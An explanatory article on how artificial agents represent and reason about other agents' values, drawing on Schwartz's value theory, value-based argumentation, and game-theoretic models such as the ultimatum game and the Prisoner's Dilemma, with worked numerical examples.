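# How artificial agents reason about the values of other agents

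## The difference between acting on values and reasoning about another agent's values

An artificial agent is a computer program that chooses actions, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Some agents book meetings or bargain over prices; others advise doctors or steer robots. Their choices affect things people care about, such as privacy, fairness and safety. Researchers have spent more than twenty years looking for ways to make programs take such values into account. Most of that work concerns the values a designer gives an agent. But an agent also interacts with people and other programs whose values differ from its own, and it may need some idea of what those values are.

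An agent reasons with values when it uses its own values to choose or justify its actions. It reasons about another agent's values when it represents what the other agent values and uses that representation to interpret, predict or influence that agent. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reason "with and about" human values, but an agent can easily do one without the other. For example, a con artist understands what the victim cares about but is unmoved by it, while a scrupulously honest clerk may have no idea what a customer wants.

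Researchers disagree about how much an artificial agent needs to know about other agents' values. Some think its own values are enough, while others think it should be able to judge a situation by the other party's values. Some researchers want agents to estimate those values from behaviour, and others rely on language models to identify them from text without an explicit model of values.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

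A value is a standard, such as privacy or fairness, that an agent uses to judge actions and outcomes across many situations. An agent's value system consists of its values and their relative importance. Two people who hold the same values have different value systems if one ranks privacy first and the other ranks it last.

The account of values that AI researchers borrow most often comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, listed five features on which earlier theorists largely agreed:

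- A value is a belief.
- It concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving.
- It reaches beyond any specific situation.
- It guides how people choose or judge behaviour, people and events.
- It has a rank in importance relative to other values.

By this test, security and independence are values, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. Schwartz adds that these beliefs come with feeling, which makes his definition hard to apply to software. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) compare ten definitions from the literature and take no position on whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction. They keep the idea most of the definitions share, that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable.

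A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about. If the goal is "Book the meeting by Friday", then by the end of Friday the agent has either reached it or failed. A value such as fairness guides what a person does, but the person does not try to "reach" it. Osman and d’Inverno quote the psychologist Kurt Lewin on this point. Not everyone separates the two terms this way, and Schwartz defines values as a kind of very general goal. Morgan and Wyner surveyed 57 papers in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and found "goal" less clearly defined than "value". In some systems, they could not tell whether the agent represented a target and planned towards it, or took one value-promoting step after another and reached a good state that way.

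A preference ranks one option above another. It is narrower than a value and often rests on one. Morgan and Wyner give the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges, perhaps because of taste, which matters more to the person than having apples as such. The same preference can also rest on different values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter on survey design, Schwartz (2023) considers people who choose "protecting freedom of speech" as their country's most important aim. Most of them presumably value tolerance and open debate, but one might belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. An observer who knows only their shared preference would wrongly expect all of them to answer the next question the same way.

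A norm is a rule or shared expectation that obliges, permits or forbids behaviour in a group. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes (2023) distinguishes conventions, which spread through a population by processes such as imitation, from prescriptions, which a central authority usually designs and enforces. Both kinds of norm concern specific behaviour. For example, "Do not show a colleague's appointments to outsiders" is a norm, and privacy is the value behind it. People often follow a norm without thinking about the value, and they can hold the value even where no norm exists.

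### The ten values and their circle

Schwartz's five features define what a value is. To identify particular values, he started from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordinated social interaction, and the survival of groups. He derived ten basic values from these requirements. Conformity, for example, is one of the ten because groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

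| Value | Central goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
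| Security | Safety and stability for self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or breach expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

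The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism sits next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and a person can usually pursue them together. Achievement and power are compatible, for example, because personal success tends to bring social standing. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking success for oneself gets in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. The two broad oppositions are openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

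Schwartz's circle of values helps an observer infer another person's values because evidence about one value is also evidence about the others. *Basic Human Values* gives the example of voting for a left-wing party. If that vote correlates most strongly with universalism and least with security, its correlations with the other values should fall step by step from universalism to security along both sides of the circle. A single act also involves several values at once. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, and Schwartz argues that this trade-off guides the behaviour.

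The evidence for the circle is broad, though the early samples were skewed. The 1994 article draws on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, who rated 56 specific values from -1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Of its 97 samples, 83 were schoolteachers or university students, and Schwartz limited the test to contemporary literate cultures. Later work found the same structure in samples from 67 nations. The order of the ten values matters more than their number, because Schwartz treats them as a continuum divided for convenience. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) divides the same continuum into 19 narrower values and supports this division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries.

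In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) call the theory a good starting point but warn that it may overstate how universal values are, and that values this abstract usually cannot be linked directly to behaviour. This weakness matters more to programmers than to psychologists. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs and another opposes it because it poisons the surroundings, yet both appeal to the good of the community. Osman and d'Inverno do not adopt a fixed list of values and would instead ask the people concerned. They report that firefighters in Costa Rica hold categorically different values from firefighters in Catalonia.

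### How a program represents a value system

Many designers therefore pick a few values that matter in one setting and give each a function that scores the possible outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, set this out formally. Each value *i* has a function *Aᵢ* that says how well an option *e* agrees with it. Each agent has a positive weight *wᵢ* for every value, and the weights add up to 1. The agent's overall score for an option is the weighted sum

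*score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)*

and the agent's value system ranks options by that score. They chose a sum because it is simple and easy to interpret. They also assume that the members of a society largely agree on what each value means, so that the functions are common to everyone and only the weights differ from group to group.

Agents can understand the same value differently. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app for mutual aid in which one community understands fairness as not asking for more help than one gives. That definition does not work for a community of volunteers who support older people, because the older people mostly receive help. There, fairness means dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. An agent can therefore misjudge how much weight another agent gives a value, or judge the weight correctly but misunderstand what the other means by the value. As Montes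 notes about the second error, one agent's expectations about another are only as accurate as its understanding of the concrete goal that the other attaches to the value.

### Agents that model other agents

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, human or software, acting in a shared environment. One common design for a software agent is the BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). It typically draws its plans from a library of templates, each suited to a particular goal and context.

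Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals, values and other mental states to others. Children develop it at around the age of four, when they begin to understand that someone else can believe a thing they themselves know to be false. The ability comes in orders, which logicians write by nesting beliefs. If *Bᵢφ* stands for "*i* believes *φ*", then:

- *BᵢBⱼφ*, "*i* believes that *j* believes *φ*", is a first-order statement from *i*'s point of view.
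- *BᵢBⱼBₖφ*, "*i* believes that *j* believes that *k* believes *φ*", is a second-order statement.

First-order theory of mind means modelling another's mental states. Higher-order theory of mind means modelling the models that others have of someone's mental states, and this nesting can go on indefinitely. The same distinction applies to values. An agent may believe that a colleague values privacy over speed, or it may believe that the colleague thinks the agent values speed over privacy.

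Standard BDI agents lack the ability to reason about another agent's values. Montes reviewed the methods researchers had added to these agents by 2023 and found that several estimated another agent's beliefs, but none specifically estimated its values. The value-based agents in the same review reasoned with a fixed set of values given to them by their designers.

### Three abilities and their names

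An agent may use its knowledge of another agent's values solely to predict what that agent will do, or it may give those values weight in its own decisions. These two abilities are distinct from each other and from acting on one's own values.

Knowing a norm does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Steels (2024), in *Values, Norms and AI*, gives the example of a driver who knows that one should stop at a red light, sees no cars coming, and drives on. The driver is aware of the norm without being aligned with it, and Steels makes the same distinction for values. Montes makes the related point that theory of mind does not by itself make agents more pro-social. Programmers have mostly used techniques for modelling others in adversarial settings, where the purpose is to win. Conversely, a considerate agent can predict others poorly, like a host who goes to great trouble over a dish the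 guests dislike.

The literature has no single name for predicting others from their values. Three terms each cover part of it:

- **Value awareness.** Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, applies this term to a system that understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. That definition rolls understanding and obedience into one. For Steels a system is value-aware as soon as it has an explicit representation of the values that determine its behaviour or that it expects of its users, whether or not anyone acts on them.
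- **Value inference.** Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trace this term to a scheme in three steps: identify which values matter in a setting, estimate how each person ranks them, and combine the rankings for the group. The scheme ends with a description of people's values and leaves open what an agent should do with it. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it also omits the task of learning from human examples how well a given decision agrees with a value.
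- **Theory of mind.** This term is wider than the ability in question, because it takes in beliefs, goals and emotions, and in practice programs built under that name have often left values out.

*VACS* (2026), a system for panels of human and AI reasoners, uses the rarer label "value profile" for the weights it infers for each member. Steels proposes another, the "moral stance", for the habit of predicting agents by assuming that they follow norms which reflect their values. This term comes closest to covering the whole ability, but the other authors discussed here do not use it.

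### Two agents schedule a meeting

In this invented example, two scheduling agents, each working for a different person, must agree on how much calendar information to exchange. The proposer makes a single offer, and the responder accepts any option it scores above 0. If the responder refuses, both get 0. Both agents score options on two values, speed and privacy, and agree on how well each option serves them. They differ only in how they weight the two values. The proposer gives speed a weight of 0.8 and privacy 0.2, while the responder gives speed 0.3 and privacy 0.7.

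| Option | Speed | Privacy | Proposer's score | Responder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: share the full calendar | 1 | -1 | 0.60 | -0.40 |
| B: share free slots only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| C: share one week's calendar | 0.8 | -0.3 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The proposer's score for A, for instance, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-1) = 0.60.

A proposer that uses only its own values offers A, its favourite. The responder scores A at -0.40 and refuses, so both end with 0. A proposer that uses the responder's values to predict its response expects this refusal. It instead offers C, which it scores highest among the remaining options, and the responder accepts but gains almost nothing. A proposer that weights both agents' scores equally compares the averages, 0.10 for A, 0.445 for B and 0.305 for C, and offers B. Compared with C, the proposer loses 0.16 and the responder gains 0.44.

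Offering C depends on a good estimate of the responder's weight on speed. The responder accepts C only if that weight is above about 0.27, and it is actually 0.3. If it were 0.25 and the proposer overestimated it, the proposer would offer C, be refused and get nothing. B is safe and worth 0.42 to the proposer, while C is worth 0.58, so offering C makes sense only when the proposer is at least 72 per cent sure the responder will accept (0.42 ÷ 0.58).

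A responder with second-order theory of mind can realise that the proposer is estimating its weights, and pretend to give speed 0.2 and privacy 0.8. C would score -0.08 with those weights, so a proposer that believed the pretence would propose B instead, and the responder would get 0.47 rather than 0.03.

Someone who saw only the offers could not tell which ability had produced them. A selfish proposer that was unsure about C would offer B, as an even-handed one does. The purely strategic proposer offers C, but so would one that gave the responder's score a tenth of the total weight.

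## The view that an agent needs only its own values

In the meeting example, the proposer that used only its own values got nothing because it ignored the chance that the responder would refuse. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018), Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon argue that an agent can avoid this mistake without working out what anyone else values. It needs its own values, a list of each action's possible outcomes, and some idea of how likely each one is. Their method adds these likelihoods to an older account of how a program can argue for an action.

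### How an agent argues for an action

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a template, called an argument scheme, for getting from a value to an action. In circumstances *R*, the agent should do action *A* because it would lead to new circumstances *S*, which would achieve goal *G*, and achieving *G* promotes value *V*. For example, a scheduling agent might reason that a client wants a meeting this week (*R*). If the agent shares the client's free slots (*A*), the other side will know when the client is available (*S*) and can fix a time (*G*), which promotes speed (*V*).

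The conclusion is provisional, and the scheme comes with 17 critical questions whose answers can overturn it. Some concern facts, such as whether the action would have the stated effect. Others concern values, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes a different value, or whether another action would promote the same value. The first version had 16 questions. In 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon added the last one, which is whether other agents could act so that the result is something other than *S*.

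To find these arguments and objections automatically, a program needs a model of what can happen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a transition system, which consists of possible states of the world and the transitions between them. Each transition represents a joint action, which combines one action from every agent, whether or not the agents are cooperating. The designer labels each transition with a plus, minus or equals sign for every value to show whether the transition promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. The same action by one agent usually appears in several joint actions, so an agent often cannot determine which transition occurs by choosing its own action.

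They illustrate this with an old puzzle. A farmer has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves them alone together, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. The farmer cares most about keeping his possessions, then about making progress, and then about having the dog's company. On the first move, only taking the chicken across promotes a value without demoting one he ranks higher. Later he can make progress with either the seeds or the dog, and he takes the dog because he likes its company. He can solve the whole puzzle this way, without planning ahead, because the animals are completely predictable and eat whatever they can.

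### Deciding between conflicting arguments

Agents often have good arguments for incompatible actions. Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework resolves such conflicts by comparing the values behind the arguments. It extends a model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which some arguments attack others and an attack defeats its target unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon attached a value to each argument and introduced audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An argument *x* defeats an argument *y* for an audience if *x* attacks *y* and the audience does not prefer *y*'s value to *x*'s.

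For example, Sarah cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. Sarah cares more about the holiday, so the attack fails and she keeps her old car. Jeremy loves cars, so the same attack succeeds for him. They agree on the facts but want different things, so neither has made a mistake.

If every cycle of attacks involves more than one value, each audience ends up with exactly one set of acceptable arguments. Some arguments are acceptable to every audience. Suppose that A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, and that A and B rest on privacy while C rests on speed. An audience that puts speed first accepts C because B's attack on it fails. An audience that puts privacy first also accepts C, because C's attack on A fails and A then defeats B, the only argument against C. In such cases an agent doesn't need to know how others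 rank the two values to give them reasons they should accept.

### Values in an agent's plans

A BDI agent often has several plans for the same goal, and programmers usually decide which one it tries first. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions* (2005), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney propose adding value functions to such agents and using argumentation to resolve conflicts between values. In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues use numbers instead of arguments. They annotate each plan with its effect on each value, and the agent picks the plans with the best weighted total.

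Their example is a robot that gets meals for an elderly person. It can choose pizza, a frozen meal or toast. Choosing pizza adds 20 to the value they call desire, but eating it subtracts 5 from health. The frozen meal adds 10 to health, and toast subtracts 10. If the robot chooses pizza, it must also choose between a local shop and a multinational chain that is cheaper but worse for the environment. Walking to the local shop adds 4 to health, though the robot can recommend this only in good weather.

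The weights change as the person's situation changes. Each value *v* has a target *T(v)* and a current level *S(v)*, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. Its importance when the agent is pursuing goal *g* is

*importance(v) = salience(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))*

where salience says how much the value matters to that goal, and the designer chooses the function *f*. Suppose that *f* simply returns the gap and that the target for health is 50. At a level of 45 the gap is 5. If a week of pizza brings the level down to 20, the gap is 30, and health counts six times as much in the next choice. This lets the robot allow a birthday cake during a diet without giving up the diet.

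The robot's highest value is to support its user, and its other values are the user's own. But the designer supplies them in advance, so the robot never has to infer the user's values from their behavior.

### Why values instead of rules

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that giving an agent a set of rules, though simpler, is inadequate outside closed environments, because no designer can foresee every situation. They consider two common designs. One makes forbidden actions impossible, much as bollards keep cars out of a park. But if someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, which endangers the people they were meant to protect. The other design gives the agent explicit rules, often with penalties for breaking them. Such an agent can break a rule, but the rules do not specify when it should, and a penalty can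 discourage it from breaking one in an emergency.

An agent that knows which values a norm serves can work out when following the norm would harm those values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* likewise treats moral reasoning as deciding what to do in a particular situation, and norms may emerge from such decisions. The agent still needs an acceptable ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving one from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which people wrote to recommend some values over others.

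Their main example is a driver in Britain, where the law requires people to drive on the left. An obstruction blocks the lane ahead. If the driver continues or slows down, the car will hit it. Stopping is safe but ends all progress, and mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. If the other lane is empty, moving into it promotes progress without risking safety, so the driver can justify breaking the rule.

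If a car is coming the other way, the driver can no longer decide what to do from their own values alone. Changing lanes works if the other driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if the other driver keeps going. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that a driver who changes lanes is assuming that the other driver is less reckless. The agent can try to justify that assumption or calculate the expected value of each action, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's method does.

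### Considering what others might do without modelling their values

In earlier versions of their theory, an agent picked the transition it wanted and argued for its own part in it. If someone objected that the other agents might act differently, the agent had to show that they would not. This meant reconstructing each other agent's reasoning, including what it believed, how it ranked its values, and what it assumed about everyone else.

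Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), say that such assumptions are hard to justify. They cite research in which agents that assumed others were like themselves performed badly. They also point out that people in experiments behave very differently, even within one culture, so a person's background is a poor guide to what they will do. An agent must also make more guesses when more agents are involved.

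The new method starts from the agent's own action instead of the transition it hopes for. The version from 2018 works as follows:

1. The agent lists the values it cares about and gives each a weight. Its own money usually has a weight of 1, and the other weights are relative to that.
2. For each of its possible actions, it lists every joint action that could result.
3. It scores each joint action by the weighted sum of how far it promotes or demotes each value.
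4. It identifies the joint action it is hoping for, with score *u₀*, and the worst one that could happen instead, with score *u₋*.
5. If *p* is the probability of the hoped-for result, the expected utility of the action is *p × u₀ + (1 − p) × u₋*.
6. It calculates this for every *p* from 0 to 1 and compares its actions.

With more than two possible results, step 5 gives a lower bound on expected utility, because it treats every result other than the hoped-for one as the worst possible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others* (2016), explain that an agent could calculate the exact value if it had a probability for each result, but that it rarely does. Using the lower bound can lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose an action scores 10 half the time, -10 very rarely, and 5 otherwise. Its expected utility is about 7.5, but the method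 gives it 0, so the agent would choose an action that always scores 1 instead.

The agent then turns its calculations into arguments. The best argument for an action is that it has the highest expected utility at every probability, which makes it dominant. A weaker argument is that the action does no harm because its expected utility is never negative. The agent can also argue that an action is best if the probability is above or below a certain point. An opponent can object that the agent has included an irrelevant value, left out a relevant one, or given one too much or too little weight. The opponent can also challenge the probability if the argument depends on it.

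The number of other agents matters less than one might expect. Although *n* agents with *m* actions each have *mⁿ* joint actions, the agent can group together all those that lead to the same result for it. Suppose that each person has a one-in-six chance of rejecting a fair offer, independently of the others. A single person then accepts with a probability of 83 per cent. If five people vote, the probability of acceptance is 96 per cent when the majority decides and 40 per cent when all five must agree. The agent can calculate these probabilities without knowing who the objectors are.

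### The Prisoner's Dilemma with more than one value

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about money should defect, since defecting pays more whatever the other does.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure each payoff against 1, the amount a player can guarantee by defecting. A payoff of 3 therefore promotes money by 2, and a payoff of 0 demotes it by 1. They then add other values. The player may care about the other player's money, feel guilty about defecting against someone who cooperates, or lose self-esteem by cooperating with someone who defects.

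| Outcome for the player | Own money only | With the other's money at 0.5 | With guilt at 1 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | -1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. For a player who cares only about money, cooperating is worth *3p − 1* and defecting is worth *4p*, so defecting is always better. For a player who gives the other player's money a weight of 0.5, cooperating is worth *1 + 2p* and defecting is worth *3.5p*, so the player should cooperate when *p* is below about 0.67 and defect when it is above. If the player also feels guilt, defecting is worth only *2.5p*, and cooperating is always better.

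The same payoffs show how much a player must care about the other for this to make a difference. If the other's money has a weight of *w* and there are no further values, cooperating is better when

*p < (4w − 1) ÷ (1 + w)*

Cooperating is never better if *w* is 0.25 or less, and always better if *w* is above about 0.67. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon put the lower limit at 0.2 in one place, but their payoffs give 0.25.) Between these limits the choice depends on *p*, but a player whose *w* is outside them can choose without knowing anything about the other player.

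Atkinson and Bench-Capon show how two advisers might argue about the choice. White recommends defecting because it always earns more. Black replies that the other player's money matters too, and that if it has a weight of 0.5, cooperating is better when *p* is below 0.67. White can say that 0.5 is too high, or bring in self-esteem. If self-esteem has a weight of 1, cooperating is worth *3p* and defecting *3.5p*, so cooperating is never better. Black can then bring in guilt. The advisers disagree about values, and they can calculate exactly how far a weight would have to move to change the advice.

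With a weight of 0.5 on the other's money, the player cooperates when the other will probably defect, and defects when the other will probably cooperate. People in experiments tend to do the opposite, rewarding those who cooperate and punishing those who do not. Different weights can produce this behaviour. For example, a player who gives guilt a weight of 3 and ignores the other's money gets *3p − 1* from cooperating and *p* from defecting. This player cooperates only when *p* is above 0.5, so its choice also depends on *p*.

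### Comparing the models with how people play

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a respondent part of a sum of money. They divide the money that way if the respondent accepts, and otherwise both get nothing. Selfish players would offer and accept the smallest possible amount. A review of 37 papers found that proposers offer 40 per cent on average, and that respondents reject 16 per cent of offers.

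In an analysis begun in 2009 and published in full in 2012, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Peter McBurney explained such behaviour with six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, generosity and equality. For instance, a low offer that the respondent accepts promotes both players' money and the proposer's contentment, but demotes equality and the respondent's contentment. On this account, people from different societies make different offers because they bring their everyday priorities into the game. But the analysis still required assumptions about which values the other player would use and how that player would rank them.

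The new method removes that assumption, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon tested it against a study of 15 small-scale societies. Their first evaluation used three sets of weights. They gave generosity a high weight for a society used to cooperating, and the respondent's contentment a high weight for one used to trading. The method recommended offering half in both cases, and a low offer for a society with neither habit. These recommendations broadly agreed with the study, in which the highest average offers were 58 and 51 per cent and the lowest was 26 per cent. The 2018 paper then matched weights to particular societies, counting offers below 35 per cent as low and those from 35 per cent up to half as fair.

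| Society | Weights | Recommended offer | Most common offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara, Indonesia | Own money 0.3, generosity 1 | Half | 50% |
| Orma, Kenya | Own money 0.3, respondent's contentment 1 | Half | 50% |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Own money 0.3 | Low | Under 25% |
| Ache, Paraguay | Own money 1, other's money 0.8, generosity 1, equality 0.5 | Half | 50% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Own money 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | Half if acceptance is unlikely, low if its probability is above 0.4 | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
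| Gnau and Au, Papua New Guinea | Own money 0.5, own contentment 1 | Fair if acceptance is unlikely, low if its probability is above 0.4 | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) |

The Hadza result is the most impressive. Hadza hunters share meat reluctantly, largely because they fear the consequences of refusing, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave generosity no weight. Under the model, a proposer should then offer half only if the respondent is likely to reject a smaller offer. In the large camp, respondents rejected 80 per cent of low offers, and proposers most often offered half. In the small camp, respondents rejected 31 per cent of low offers, and the most common offer was 20 per cent.

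The Gnau fit the model less well. They accepted 60 per cent of all offers, which is above the model's switching point of 40 per cent. Under the model, a low offer is the better choice at that rate, but the Gnau most often made a fair one. The model would match their behaviour only if they accepted low offers much less often than other offers.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after the results of the study were known, and they say the weights reflect their own opinions of each society. With six weights to adjust, a good fit is easy to get. They propose a better test, in which researchers measure people's values with a questionnaire and then predict how those people will play.

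The method also compares all the offers at the same probability of acceptance. This does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players choose independently, but in the ultimatum game the respondent sees the offer before deciding, so the proposer needs a separate probability for each offer. For a proposer who cares only about money, the method recommends a low offer at every probability. But if respondents accept 20 per cent of offers of 20 out of 100, the rate for low offers in the large Hadza camp, and 90 per cent of offers of 50, the low offer earns the proposer 16 on average and the equal offer earns 45.

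### A simulation with four kinds of agent

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared simulated agents with data on 5,950 demands and replies from real ultimatum games. They built four models:

- Self-interested agents care only about money and learn from experience which demands pay best.
- Value agents weigh wealth against fairness, and differ in how much they care about each.
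- Norm agents do what they think others expect, judging by the offers and replies they have seen.
- The combined model is a population in which some agents follow values and others follow norms.

The value agents do not consider the other player. As proposers, they demand the share that best satisfies their own values, whatever the chance of refusal. As responders, they accept if the money satisfies their values better than a refusal, which they treat as perfectly fair but worth no money. They take the view further than Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agents, which allow for different replies.

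| Players | Average demand out of 1,000 | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 562 | 81% |
| Self-interested agents | 551 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 50% |

The value agents come very close to the human results, but Mercuur and colleagues fitted them to those results. They tried three formulas for combining the two values and kept the one that gave a realistic spread of demands. Then they searched for the average and the spread of people's priorities that best matched the human data. This gave them two adjustable numbers to match two averages, while the self-interested model had only one adjustable number. In the best fit, the average agent cared more about fairness than wealth, with weights of about 1.28 and 0.73. The study did not measure whether real players have such priorities.

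How people change over ten rounds is harder to reproduce. Their demands rise slightly, while acceptance falls and then recovers. The value agents cannot reproduce this because they never learn. The combined model did best, for example with 10 norm agents among the 32 players. Most of its results fell within the range of the human data, but it did not reproduce the recovery in acceptance after the fifth round.

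The norm agents improved the fit because they take other players' behavior into account. A norm agent in the role of proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand that responders have refused and the highest they have accepted. It doesn't model what responders value, but it does estimate what they expect. The simulation therefore supports the claim that an agent can do without a model of others' values, at least for imitating average human play, but not the stronger claim that an agent's own values are enough.

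### Where the probabilities come from

With Atkinson and Bench-Capon's method, an agent can work out how its choice depends on *p*, but not what *p* is. This does not matter when one action is dominant. Otherwise, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest looking for evidence that the other agent will cooperate, such as results from earlier experiments or the fact that the other is a relative or a teammate. But people expect relatives to cooperate largely because relatives tend to care about each other, so an agent that relies on kinship assumes something about the other's values, even though it does not represent them.

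A player with no idea of *p* can sometimes still limit the possible loss. If the player gives the other's money a weight of 0.5, cooperating when defecting would have been better loses at most 0.5, and defecting when cooperating would have been better loses at most 1, so cooperating is the safer choice.

Past behaviour is a good source of probabilities when the next agent resembles earlier ones. Suppose that earlier responders accepted the scheduling proposer's full calendar 40 per cent of the time, free slots 95 per cent of the time and one week's calendar 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates by the proposer's own scores for the three options gives expected scores of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.35, so the proposer offers free slots, and the responder accepts. The proposer scores 0.16 less than if it had known this responder's values, but far more than if the responder had refused.

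Past behaviour can be a useless guide to a new population. Machiguenga responders rejected only one offer, though more than three-quarters of the offers they received were below 30 per cent. A proposer who learned from them would offer 20 out of 100 and expect to keep 80. In the large Hadza camp, where responders rejected four out of five low offers, the same proposer would earn 16 on average. The proposer would notice only after a series of refusals, and an agent that meets each partner once may never find out.

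Acceptance rates also can't guide a proposer when an option is new. Suppose the scheduling proposer can now share the full calendar with the names removed, which scores 0.9 on speed and -0.2 on privacy. The proposer's own score for this is 0.68. Offering free slots has an expected score of 0.40, so the new offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above 59 per cent. No one has made this offer before, so the proposer has no record to consult. If it knew that the responder weights speed at 0.3 and privacy at 0.7, it could calculate that the responder scores the offer at 0.13 and would accept. The main reason to model another agent's values is that the model also applies to new offers, provided that the agent can estimate those values well enough.

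An agent also needs to know others' values if it wants to persuade them. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge, people accept an argument only if it succeeds under their own ranking of values, so a persuader often has to find out that ranking. An agent that has to justify its action to a particular person often needs to know that person's values, even if it could choose the action without knowing them.

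An agent needs to know about the other agent even to act on some of its own values. In the ultimatum game, a proposer can value the respondent's contentment, and the model labels an offer of more than half as promoting it. But the Gnau and the Au often reject such offers, because in their societies accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt. A proposer who wanted to please them and relied on the model's labels would make an offer they did not want.

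## The view that an agent should judge the situation by the other's values

An agent that only has to choose its own action can often rely on its own values and a few probabilities. Agreeing on a rule is harder, because the rule will bind everyone and the others can reject it. Montes argues in a 2023 thesis that an agent negotiating a rule has to look at each proposal as the others would. If it judges only by its own values, it will keep suggesting rules that nobody else wants.

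### Why shared rules need more than one viewpoint

The agents in the previous section never change the values they start with, and mostly use them to choose their own actions. Montes thinks this leaves out what values are for. Schwartz holds that people cannot meet their basic needs alone, so they use values as a vocabulary for telling each other their goals and winning each other's cooperation. An agent that can apply this vocabulary only to itself can do little with it when dealing with others.

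Because values belong to individuals but a prescriptive norm applies to the whole group, Montes proposes that agents bargain over which norms to adopt. The result will probably not be ideal by anyone's values, and how fairly it combines them depends on how the bargaining works and how much power each agent has. To make an offer that might be accepted, an agent must be able to estimate how good the offer is by the other agent's values.

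Earlier programs for choosing norms could not do this. Their designers listed the values that each norm supports, and the program used the list to pick a set of norms. Montes objects that values then become mere labels, because the program contains no account of what they mean in the situation.

### Scoring a rule by what it leads to

Montes replaces the labels with semantics functions, which define what a value means in one setting by scoring each outcome from -1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly promotes it). In an earlier position paper, Montes and three colleagues show why the setting matters with the example of gender equality, which at work could mean equal pay and promotion for equal work, and at home an even split of the chores. They also prefer a continuous scale to a goal that an agent either reaches or misses, since most outcomes serve a value only partly.

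A group's norm changes how likely different outcomes are, whether it makes an action impossible or only punishes it. The norm's alignment with a value is the expected score of those outcomes under that value. If a norm leads to an outcome scored 0.8 three times out of four and to one scored -0.4 otherwise, its alignment is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (-0.4) = 0.5. On this account, a norm is good only to the extent that its consequences are good.

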